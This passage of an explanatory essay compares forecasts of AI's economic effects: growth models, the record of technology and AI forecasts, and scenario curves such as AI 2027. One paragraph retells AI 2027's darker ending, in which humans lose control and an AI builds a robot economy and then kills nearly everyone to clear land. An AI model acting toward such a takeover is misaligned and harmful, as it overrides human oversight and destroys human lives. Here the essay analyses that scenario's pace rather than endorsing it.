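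But people can check what a given value of m implies. If m is 2, meaning two hidden dollars for every visible one, hidden investment would come to 8% of GDP, and at 10 it would come to 40%. Most hidden investment is working time spent on training, cleaning up data and redesigning processes. Researchers could survey employees about how many hours they spend on these tasks. If the total is 1% or 2% of their time, hidden investment can't be concealing a large boom.

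The timing of productivity growth could also be evidence against the model. Hidden investment holds measured growth down only while investment is growing faster than the capital stock. AI investment can't outpace the capital stock forever, and when it slows, measured productivity should speed up within a few years, as it did in year 3 of the example. If AI spending levels off and productivity stays flat, the hidden assets probably weren't worth what firms paid for them.

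Individual firms offer an earlier test. In the factory data, early adopters were growing faster within about four years. At that pace, firms that seriously reorganised around generative AI in 2024 should be pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't by 2028. To test this, researchers would have to choose the firms now and include any that later fail. The personal computer suggests a longer wait, since productivity picked up around 1995, fourteen years after the IBM PC was launched. On that timeline, the gains from ChatGPT's generation of AI would show up by 2036, and anyone still asking for patience in 2040 should have to explain why AI is slower than the PC.

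American TFP growth slowed by 1.23 percentage points a year after 2004, and many people hoped that uncounted digital investment was the reason. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the model to add the hidden investment back in their 2018 draft, growth was higher in both periods, but the slowdown grew to 1.68 points. They reported this plainly, and it's a good sign for the model that it can produce results its builders didn't want.

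### Why the gains might also stay moderate

A J-curve delays the gains without limiting them. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas go further and argue that growth will stay well below what many AI developers predict. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider anything above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, even though they think an explosion in capabilities is already under way.

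They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the present rate) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Seen this way, 4–5% is a bold forecast, since it would double the size of an already rich economy by about 2041.

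Moll and Imas argue that growth will reach double digits only if five conditions hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Somebody has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. And AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

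How people spend their money affects how much bottlenecks limit the economic gains from AI. Suppose AI automates half of the economy, measured by spending, and leaves the other half unchanged. If people always want the two kinds of goods in fixed proportions, the unautomated half soon becomes a bottleneck. Workers move into that half, but total output can at most double. If people instead keep spending half of their money on each kind, however cheap the automated goods become, output rises with the square root of the productivity gain in the automated half.

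| Productivity gain in the automated half | Total output, fixed proportions | Total output, fixed spending shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times |

With the same technology, a hundredfold gain over 15 years would therefore mean growth of 4.7% a year in one case and 16.6% in the other. In the first case, people use the savings on automated goods to buy more of everything else, and automated goods fall from 50% of spending to 1%. Farming went much the same way. It employed about 40% of American workers around 1900 and employs under 2% now, so even a huge improvement in tractors would hardly change GDP.

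Moll and Imas expect some goods and services to stay expensive, including messy work that is hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and services in which people want to deal with another person. AI can't make more land, for example. They also suspect that people who work in AI generalise from their own surroundings, where automation is moving fast.

They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. This is a safer claim than the one in their essay, because they would win the bet even if growth reached 12%, when their baseline would be badly wrong.

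### The reply from those who expect explosive growth

Standard growth theory allows explosive growth, as Moll and Imas themselves stress. Normally, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains because there aren't enough people to work with them. If machines can do the people's work too, this limit goes away. Growth then settles at

growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − wear

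If an economy invests a quarter of its output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by about 3% a year. If each dollar spent on AI and robots produced a dollar of output a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year. So for automation to produce rapid growth, the automated capital also has to recoup its cost quickly, or keep improving because AI is doing the research.

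People who expect explosive growth can best answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that the bottlenecks will be automated too. In the fixed-proportions case, output can only double because half of the economy never changes. If AI and robots took over 90% of the economy, the limit would be ten times today's output, and at 99% it would be a hundred times. The more a bottleneck holds back output, the more it is worth automating the next task. If no tasks are left that only people can do, this kind of bottleneck disappears. Davidson's 2021 report relies on a similar point, that full automation would restart the feedback loop behind thousands of years of accelerating growth.

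Those who expect faster gains can also question the comparison with electricity. Unlike a motor, an AI system can help with the reorganisation it requires, such as writing new procedures, moving data and training staff. New firms can use AI from the start, and McElheran's younger plants coped better than the older ones. If AI speeds up the reorganisation as well as the work, the delay could be much shorter than it was for the motor or the PC.

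Moll and Imas still have the stronger argument for the next 10 to 15 years. Going from automating 50% of the economy to 99% means automating care, construction and transport as well as office work, which requires building factories and then the machines they make. However, their five conditions aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research might also speed up robot design and defence against cyberattacks, so all five are more likely to hold than if they were independent. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, when there could be very few things that only people can do.

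Spending data could provide early evidence of how much AI will raise growth. If the prices of automated services and their share of spending both collapse, growth will depend on the tasks AI still can't do. If people buy enough additional services to keep that share from falling, double-digit growth becomes much more plausible.

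## Whether forecasters have overestimated or underestimated AI

Moll and Imas's bet on American growth will be settled by 2033. Researchers can test Amara's law only on forecasts that, like this bet, specify a date and a quantity. People have made many such forecasts about technology in general and, since about 2016, about AI.

### Long-range forecasts in general

Dated forecasts are usually scored with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) applied this rule to about 300 forecasts. According to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared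 with 14% of longer ones. Events were as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it.

A larger study by the same research firm, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), scored 423 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population. About a third of the forecasts succeeded, whatever their length, compared with 21% for random guesses. The scoring rule favors long forecasts, since it gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only six years. Again, predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

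If Amara's law applied to dates, short-term forecasts would tend to be too early and long-term ones too late. Mullins plotted the errors against the length of the forecast and found no such trend. But her data include only forecasts of ten years or more, which leaves out what most people would call the short run. She could also calculate errors only for the 236 of 423 events that had happened.

Leaving out events that cannot be dated can reverse the result. Mullins had 58 forecasts from expert panels but could date only 19 of the events. Those 19 happened an average of six years earlier than the experts expected, which makes the experts look too cautious. But if most of the other 39 events never happened, the experts were too optimistic in up to two-thirds of their forecasts.

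Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for the expert panels. Extrapolation seems to work especially well in computing. Albright (2002) reviewed innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but fewer than half were right in any other field. Albright attributes this difference to cost and performance trends that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar divide in 81 military forecasts for 2020, with forecasts about information technology doing much better than those about weapons and vehicles.

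Open Philanthropy (2017) points out that nobody knows how obvious Kahn and Wiener's forecasts seemed to experts at the time. Lists like theirs are also a poor test of underestimation, because judges can check which of the listed innovations arrived, but innovations nobody foresaw aren't on the list.

*Futurism's Track Record* suggests a different reading of Amara's law, based on its author's impressions rather than scored data. It holds that futurists are usually right about what will become feasible but often expect it too early, while educated opinion in general badly underestimates what will be feasible. If so, the law's two errors are made by two different groups.

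### Simon, self-driving cars and radiologists

AI's founders mostly expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. His most famous forecast, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960. It was wrong by either date, though the rest of the passage was more accurate. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so he greatly overestimated capability but expected a fairly modest effect on employment.

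The statistician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin an explosive development of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, sixteen years later than his first date.

Quotations like these exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Marvin Minsky, another founder, was famously quoted in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

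Forecasts for self-driving cars fit the first half of Amara's law well. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. It never did, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had funded to write the software. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but they provided almost none. Giving up on the technology in 2022 would also have been a mistake, because by the end of 2025 Alphabet's Waymo was selling several hundred thousand driverless rides a week in a few American cities.

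Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton had forecast both what AI would be able to do and how that would affect radiologists, and the effect was much further off. Software did learn to match radiologists at spotting particular conditions, but radiologists also choose scans, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton later said he had meant only the reading of images.

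People remember these forecasts partly because they failed. These examples show that prominent forecasters can expect too much of AI, but not how often they do.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid this problem because someone chooses the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored their median answers in 2023. Six milestones had come sooner than expected and six were late, so the forecasts look unbiased.

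The forecasts appear to fit Amara's pattern, with near dates too optimistic and far dates too pessimistic, but scoring them in 2023 would produce this pattern by itself. All six milestones that came early, such as writing simple Python programs, had a median forecast date of 2026. The late ones, such as folding laundry and beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had dates no later than 2023. In 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could already have come early, but it could not yet have been late.

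Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and this time nine milestones arrived sooner than the researchers expected and none arrived late. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

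Alexander thinks people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. If respondents say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the event happens in 2023, their first forecast will be about one year too early and their second about five years too late. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, the median date was 2061 when Grace asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about automating every occupation.

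Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. In December 2024, another survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

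Experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected a shorter wait. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### Todd's forecasts and Cotra's revision

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published his review in October 2026. It covers the previous 18 months and includes his own forecasts, some of which he made for the same expert panel in August 2025. The superforecasters in the table are people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

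| Forecast | Whose | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | passed in April |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
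| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd's forecast was off by 62 percentage points, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The gap looks large partly because scores change fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, so his timing was off by a little over three years.

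He did better on the time horizon. He predicted six hours at 80% success, and in October that seemed on course. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she guessed higher in case growth had sped up. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, less than two months after her first forecast, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

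She also had a reason to expect long tasks to get easier. A month of software work usually breaks into shorter pieces that different people can do, while an hour of debugging doesn't. If AI systems can handle each piece and keep good records, they may be able to finish a month-long project with a horizon much shorter than a month.

Her January forecast was too low, but her March one may prove too high. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scores five points higher on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly 80 hours by the usual conversion. A forecaster who was too low once won't necessarily be too low again, especially after correcting for the error. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups also raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

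### How much the recent misses prove

Todd says his forecasts were wrong mainly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, that means expecting about 10 points a year instead of 14. After 18 months, the forecast is 6 points too low, enough to make a time horizon forecast too low by a factor of 2.3. The same mistake would lower forecasts for mathematics, programming and probably revenue.

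The five rows of the table therefore aren't five independent tests. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, they tell us as much about the average bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Adding more benchmarks from the same 18 months would hardly help. A forecaster who had assumed in 2025 that the faster trend would continue might have got nearly everything right, and one slowdown could have made nearly everyone too optimistic.

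Whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI also depends on which questions they were asked. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025, and their median answers were too high on some questions and too low on others.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
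| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |

This is a much better record than Todd's review suggests, though it comes from an unusually optimistic group, half of whom expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They also had some luck with timing. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before seeing the result. Later respondents raised their answers.

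Even this group expected the leading companies' annual revenue rate to reach only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 questions from an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, it found no bias either way.

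People who run AI companies have tended to predict change too early. AI Forecast Ledger counts as misses Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It has settled only five forecasts in all, and whether agents "joined the workforce" depends on the definition. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too early, and that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI 2027 scenario was also somewhat too fast, with measured progress at about three-quarters of its pace by July 2026. An error of a year is much smaller than Simon's thirty-year error on chess, but a leader whose forecasts are all a year early will still be marked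 wrong at each deadline.

### Whether Amara's law holds for AI

Since 2022, most researchers and professional forecasters have underestimated short-run progress in AI capability, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts. The law's claim that people underestimate long-run change has held up better, because the 2016 and 2024 surveys put achievements in mathematics decades too late. A critic who cites Amara's law to argue that next year's AI systems will disappoint therefore relies on a pattern that recent forecasts contradict.

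Amara's law is about a technology's effects, for which there is less evidence. Ford, Lyft and Hinton all expected changes that didn't come when they predicted. But the forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected almost no change in GDP or employment by 2026, so they didn't overestimate the short-run effects. When their forecasts of AI use and revenue were wrong, they were too low. Some prominent people have tended to overestimate AI's short-run effects, but there is little sign that forecasters in general have.

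Nobody can yet test whether people underestimate the long-run effects of current AI, because ChatGPT is four years old and Licklider's and Gates's versions of the saying both put the long run at ten years. Some existing forecasts will help test it later. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel answered. If the true figure is 40%, that would support Amara's law for adoption. For economic effects, Moll and Imas's forecast of 4–5% growth is a better test, because it has a date and is low enough that growth could exceed it or fall short.

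## What each view implies for scenarios of an AI transition

Unlike a growth forecast, which can be a single number, a scenario has to describe how change unfolds over the years, so its writer has to choose a curve, often without mentioning it. That choice largely determines when people in the scenario notice a change, how long the fastest part lasts and whether life settles down afterwards.

On a logistic curve, the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln(81)/r, or about 6.3 of the curve's early doubling times, however high the ceiling is. A curve that started out doubling every seven months would make that climb in under four years and then level off. An exponential has no separate fast phase, because every tenfold rise takes the same 3.3 doubling times, and people notice the growth when it reaches their own job or town. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, every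 tenfold rise uses up about 30% of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so most of the change comes near the end.

Amara's law doesn't supply a curve. It tells a writer to include some disappointing years before the large effects arrive.

| View | When people notice | Fast phase | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | on the way to the midpoint | about six early doubling times | a stable period near the ceiling |
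| Amara's law | after an early disappointment | any length | anything |
| Exponential | when the effects reach them | no separate phase | the same growth rate until an input runs short |
| Faster than exponential | late | the last few doublings | a limit from outside the equation, or a collapse |

### Different curves for capability and adoption

A scenario can use one of these shapes for capability and another for adoption. Suppose the economy would gain 4% if everyone made full use of today's AI, and this potential gain doubles every two years as AI improves. Adoption is logistic, with a growth rate of 0.5 and its midpoint at year 6. The realised gain is the potential gain multiplied by adoption:

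realised gain = 4% × 2^(t/2) × 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(t − 6)))

The last column shows what people would expect if they simply assumed a gain of 2 percentage points a year.

| Year | Potential gain | Adoption | Realised gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 1.0% | 4% |
| 4 | 16% | 27% | 4.3% | 8% |
| 6 | 32% | 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 8 | 64% | 73% | 47% | 16% |
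| 10 | 128% | 88% | 113% | 20% |

In year 2, the potential has doubled, but people have received only a quarter of what they expected. By year 8, they have received almost three times what they expected. Capability grows exponentially throughout and adoption follows an ordinary S-curve, yet people would experience Amara's pattern.

Anyone looking for a ceiling could also mistake a slowdown in the realised gain for the start of a plateau. At first the gain doubles every 10 months, because capability and adoption are both rising quickly. By year 10 it takes about 21 months to double, as its growth slows to the two-year doubling time of capability.

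The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the first column, the potential gain stops growing at year 6. In the second, adoption is slower, with a rate of 0.25 and a midpoint at year 15. In the last, each doubling of the potential gain takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Year | Potential stops at 32% | Slow adoption | Original example | Shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
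| 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 16% | 3.1% | 16% | 21% |
| 8 | 23% | 9.5% | 47% | 84% |
| 10 | 28% | 29% | 113% | 337% |

Slow adoption and a capability plateau produce almost the same gain at year 10. With slow adoption, the gain reaches 82% two years later, but with a plateau it can never pass 32%.

Even in the plateau case, the gain rises from 16% to 28% over several years after capability stops improving. Falling prices could add to this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A scenario in which AI research stalls tomorrow should therefore still include a great deal of change. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* offers policymakers five scenarios that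 range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and even the winter would begin with today's systems getting cheaper.

### The pace of AI 2027

The best-known scenario of accelerating progress is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. The scenario measures the speedup with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week.

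| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | |
| March 2027 | 4 | AI that does all the coding of the best engineer, faster and cheaper |
| June 2027 | 10 | |
| August 2027 | 25 | AI that does the same for all AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | |
| December 2027 | | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. OpenBrain's computing power grows at its usual speed, so in June, when the multiplier is 10, overall progress is about five times as fast as normal.

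AI 2027 also includes limits on progress. It describes a multiplier of 100, under which the cost of training a model of fixed ability would halve every 3.65 days. It predicts perhaps five to ten such halvings before progress plateaus, because faster research also reaches the limits sooner. In the scenario, OpenBrain is close to the limits of its current kind of AI by September 2027.

For its first milestone, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025) starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40–45% odds to the horizon growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Lifland thought exponential growth equally likely, Jurkovic thought it slightly more likely, and both gave 10% to a slowdown. These odds don't account for AI helping with AI research, which would speed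 up growth in all three cases.

Critics object most to the 10% rule. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. A starting horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes would give the same date. Lifland and Jurkovic can reply that they need the curve only until AI reaches the horizon the milestone requires, and that doubling times had recently shortened. But their reasons for expecting shorter doublings don't support 10% over 3% or 20%.

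The choice of curve matters more when the required horizon is long. Jurkovic's central estimate was that AI would need to handle tasks of a month and a half. Starting from March 2025, the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches that in 29 months and the exponential in 45. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, which takes 37 months with shrinking doubling times and 73 on the exponential. The forecast was also sensitive to other parts of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a coding error that had overstated how much AI would help along the way and moved their median by about nine months. Improvements described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full automation of coding by three to five years.

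We can't yet tell from the time horizons whether doubling times are shrinking in this way. The 10% rule gives an 80% horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026. A plain exponential from the same starting point, with the 3.6-month doubling time recently reported for METR's trend, also gives about 12 hours. By November 2027, the exponential gives 120 hours, or three weeks of work, while the 10% rule gives 880 hours, or about five months. That gap should be large enough to measure, provided that long enough test tasks are available.

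The AI 2027 scenario moves even faster than this curve. It has AI completing tasks that take humans several years by March 2027, when the 10% rule alone gives 38 hours. Its authors never presented it as their median forecast. Alexander, who helped write it as well as *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

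### How the scenario has scored

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%, with a central estimate of 75%. At a steady 75%, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become 43, moving the date from December 2027 to about November 2028. The full 70–90% range gives dates from spring 2028 to early 2029.

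The average hides large differences between the predictions. According to Todd, in the scenario the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI's contribution to research was further behind schedule, partly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The scenario was furthest off on how many people would name AI as a major public problem. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI companies from mid-2026, and there was little sign of that.

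A score of 75% is impressive for a scenario this detailed, but it is weak evidence about the part in which progress accelerates. The authors wrote that they based 2025 and 2026 mainly on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. AI's effects on its own development become the main driver of progress in 2027, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depicted. The scores therefore support extrapolating trends more than they support a runaway loop. The group's November forecasts, which rely on METR's investigation of Anthropic, are a separate argument for the loop.

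Naam objects to the level of the scenario's curve as well as its shape, because the curve shows time horizons more than a hundred times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. If growth is exponential, an error in the level only delays the scenario. If the horizon for real work doubles every 3.6 months, it closes a 111-fold gap in about two years. If it grows more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay is longer and keeps increasing.

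### A transition with slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transition. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (also the title of their 2025 essay), they argue that effects on society will be gradual even if capability keeps advancing rapidly. Developers have to turn a capability into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

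Narayanan and Kapoor say that 2027 will look much like 2025. They don't consider this a sceptical view, since they compare AI to electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They compare doing so to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. Their modesty is reasonable, but it makes their view harder to test than AI 2027. They say that neither a disappointing model should count for their view nor a breakthrough against it, which leaves only evidence about how AI is used and what effects it has. Todd's observation that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment is consistent with their view, though the layered example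 would also produce tiny effects at this stage.

The example also shows a weakness in relying on diffusion alone. Under slow adoption, the gain stays below 10% for eight years and then passes 80% by year 12, a rise too fast to call gradual. Slow adoption postpones the effects of exponential capability, but they stay moderate only if something also limits the gain from full use.

Narayanan and Kapoor do argue for such a limit. They think many of the constraints on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. These constraints resemble the bottlenecks that Moll and Imas describe. But AI could help remove them in other ways, such as by helping to build better laboratories or drafting rules that an agency has put off writing for years. How far that would go is a more useful disagreement than whether AI capability will plateau, which the slow-diffusion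 view doesn't require.

### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei agrees that the outside world limits what intelligence can do, but expects AI to get around many of the limits eventually. He expects the next 50–100 years of progress in biology to take 5–10 years, counting from when AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and developers can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

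He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. Scientists could often have made these discoveries earlier. For example, they had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for some 25 years before they turned it into a tool for editing genes. He bases his tenfold speedup on the conclusion that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

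Amodei doubts that a century of biological progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. He is also open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten years. These views are consistent if delays are fixed and projects can run side by side. Suppose each new treatment needs three year-long trials in a row. No treatment can arrive before the end of year 3, however intelligent the AI is, but a thousand could arrive then. Amara's pattern of little change at first and much more later could therefore appear even if hospitals adopted every treatment immediately.

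Amodei is less confident about economies, where people and institutions are harder to get around. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in 5–10 years. Ten years of such growth would multiply the region's income about sixfold, from his figure of $2,000 per person to about $12,000, before allowing for population growth. That is close to China's level, so catching up would take the full ten years.

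Amodei doesn't say in "Machines of Loving Grace" what follows the compressed century. If research stayed ten times as fast, 30 years would bring three centuries' worth of progress in biology. If the important discoveries ran out first, progress would level off, with people living long, healthy lives. A writer who sets a story 30 years after powerful AI has to choose between these outcomes, because the decade the essay describes is consistent with both.

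### The world after 2, 10 and 30 years

To show how far apart the scenarios' growth rates are, the table gives the size of an economy relative to its starting point. The row for 4.7% growth falls within Moll and Imas's baseline, and Roodman's row uses a smooth version of his median path for world output, starting in 2026.

| Growth path | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
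| 2% a year | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% a year | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Roodman's hyperbola | 1.2 | 3.2 | infinite after 21 years |
| 20% a year (Amodei's hope for poor countries) | 1.4 | 6.2 | 237 |
| Doubling every year (robots in AI 2027) | 4 | 1,024 | 1 billion |

The first three paths are within about 15% of one another after two years. After 30 years, one leads to an ordinary rich economy, another leads to an economy four times today's size, and the third no longer gives a meaningful result.

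The last row comes from the darker of the two endings of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, in which OpenBrain races on and humans lose control. In this scenario, AI directs the construction of factories in special zones where governments waive the rules. By the end of 2028 these zones make a million robots a month, and they would double their output in about a year even without trading with the rest of the economy. In 2029 most diseases have cures and hardly anyone's work is needed. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean, and that year the AI kills nearly everyone to clear the remaining land. By 2035 it is taking planets apart for materials.

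None of these paths has to last 30 years, and the layered example shows why a writer shouldn't extend one that far by default. By year 30 its potential gain would be about 131,000%, making the economy more than 1,300 times larger, and the writer would see no sign of trouble in the formula. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI might bring a series of transformations instead of a single leap. If so, year 10 could fall in a lull between two of them.

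### Naming the limit

Someone who expects S-curves would ask why limits on money, electricity and chip factories don't stop the growth of AI 2027's robot economy before it runs out of land. An extrapolator would ask Narayanan and Kapoor how many decades they mean, and would object to any scenario in which a plateau begins at today's level only because the scenario was written today.

People who expect faster-than-exponential growth would object to a fixed doubling time in a scenario where AI does the research. They could also question why, in Amodei's scenario, progress in biology stays ten times as fast while the AI behind it keeps improving. Anyone who takes Amara's law seriously would doubt that an economy can reorganise within a year of superintelligence. They would also doubt that 2040 will be uneventful just because 2027 was.

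Writers can avoid most of these mistakes by stating what is growing, what will limit it and when that limit will bind.

| Scenario | What grows | What limits it | When the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, research | progress in algorithms | computing power for experiments | from June 2027 |
| AI 2027, robots | factories and robots | land | early 2030 |
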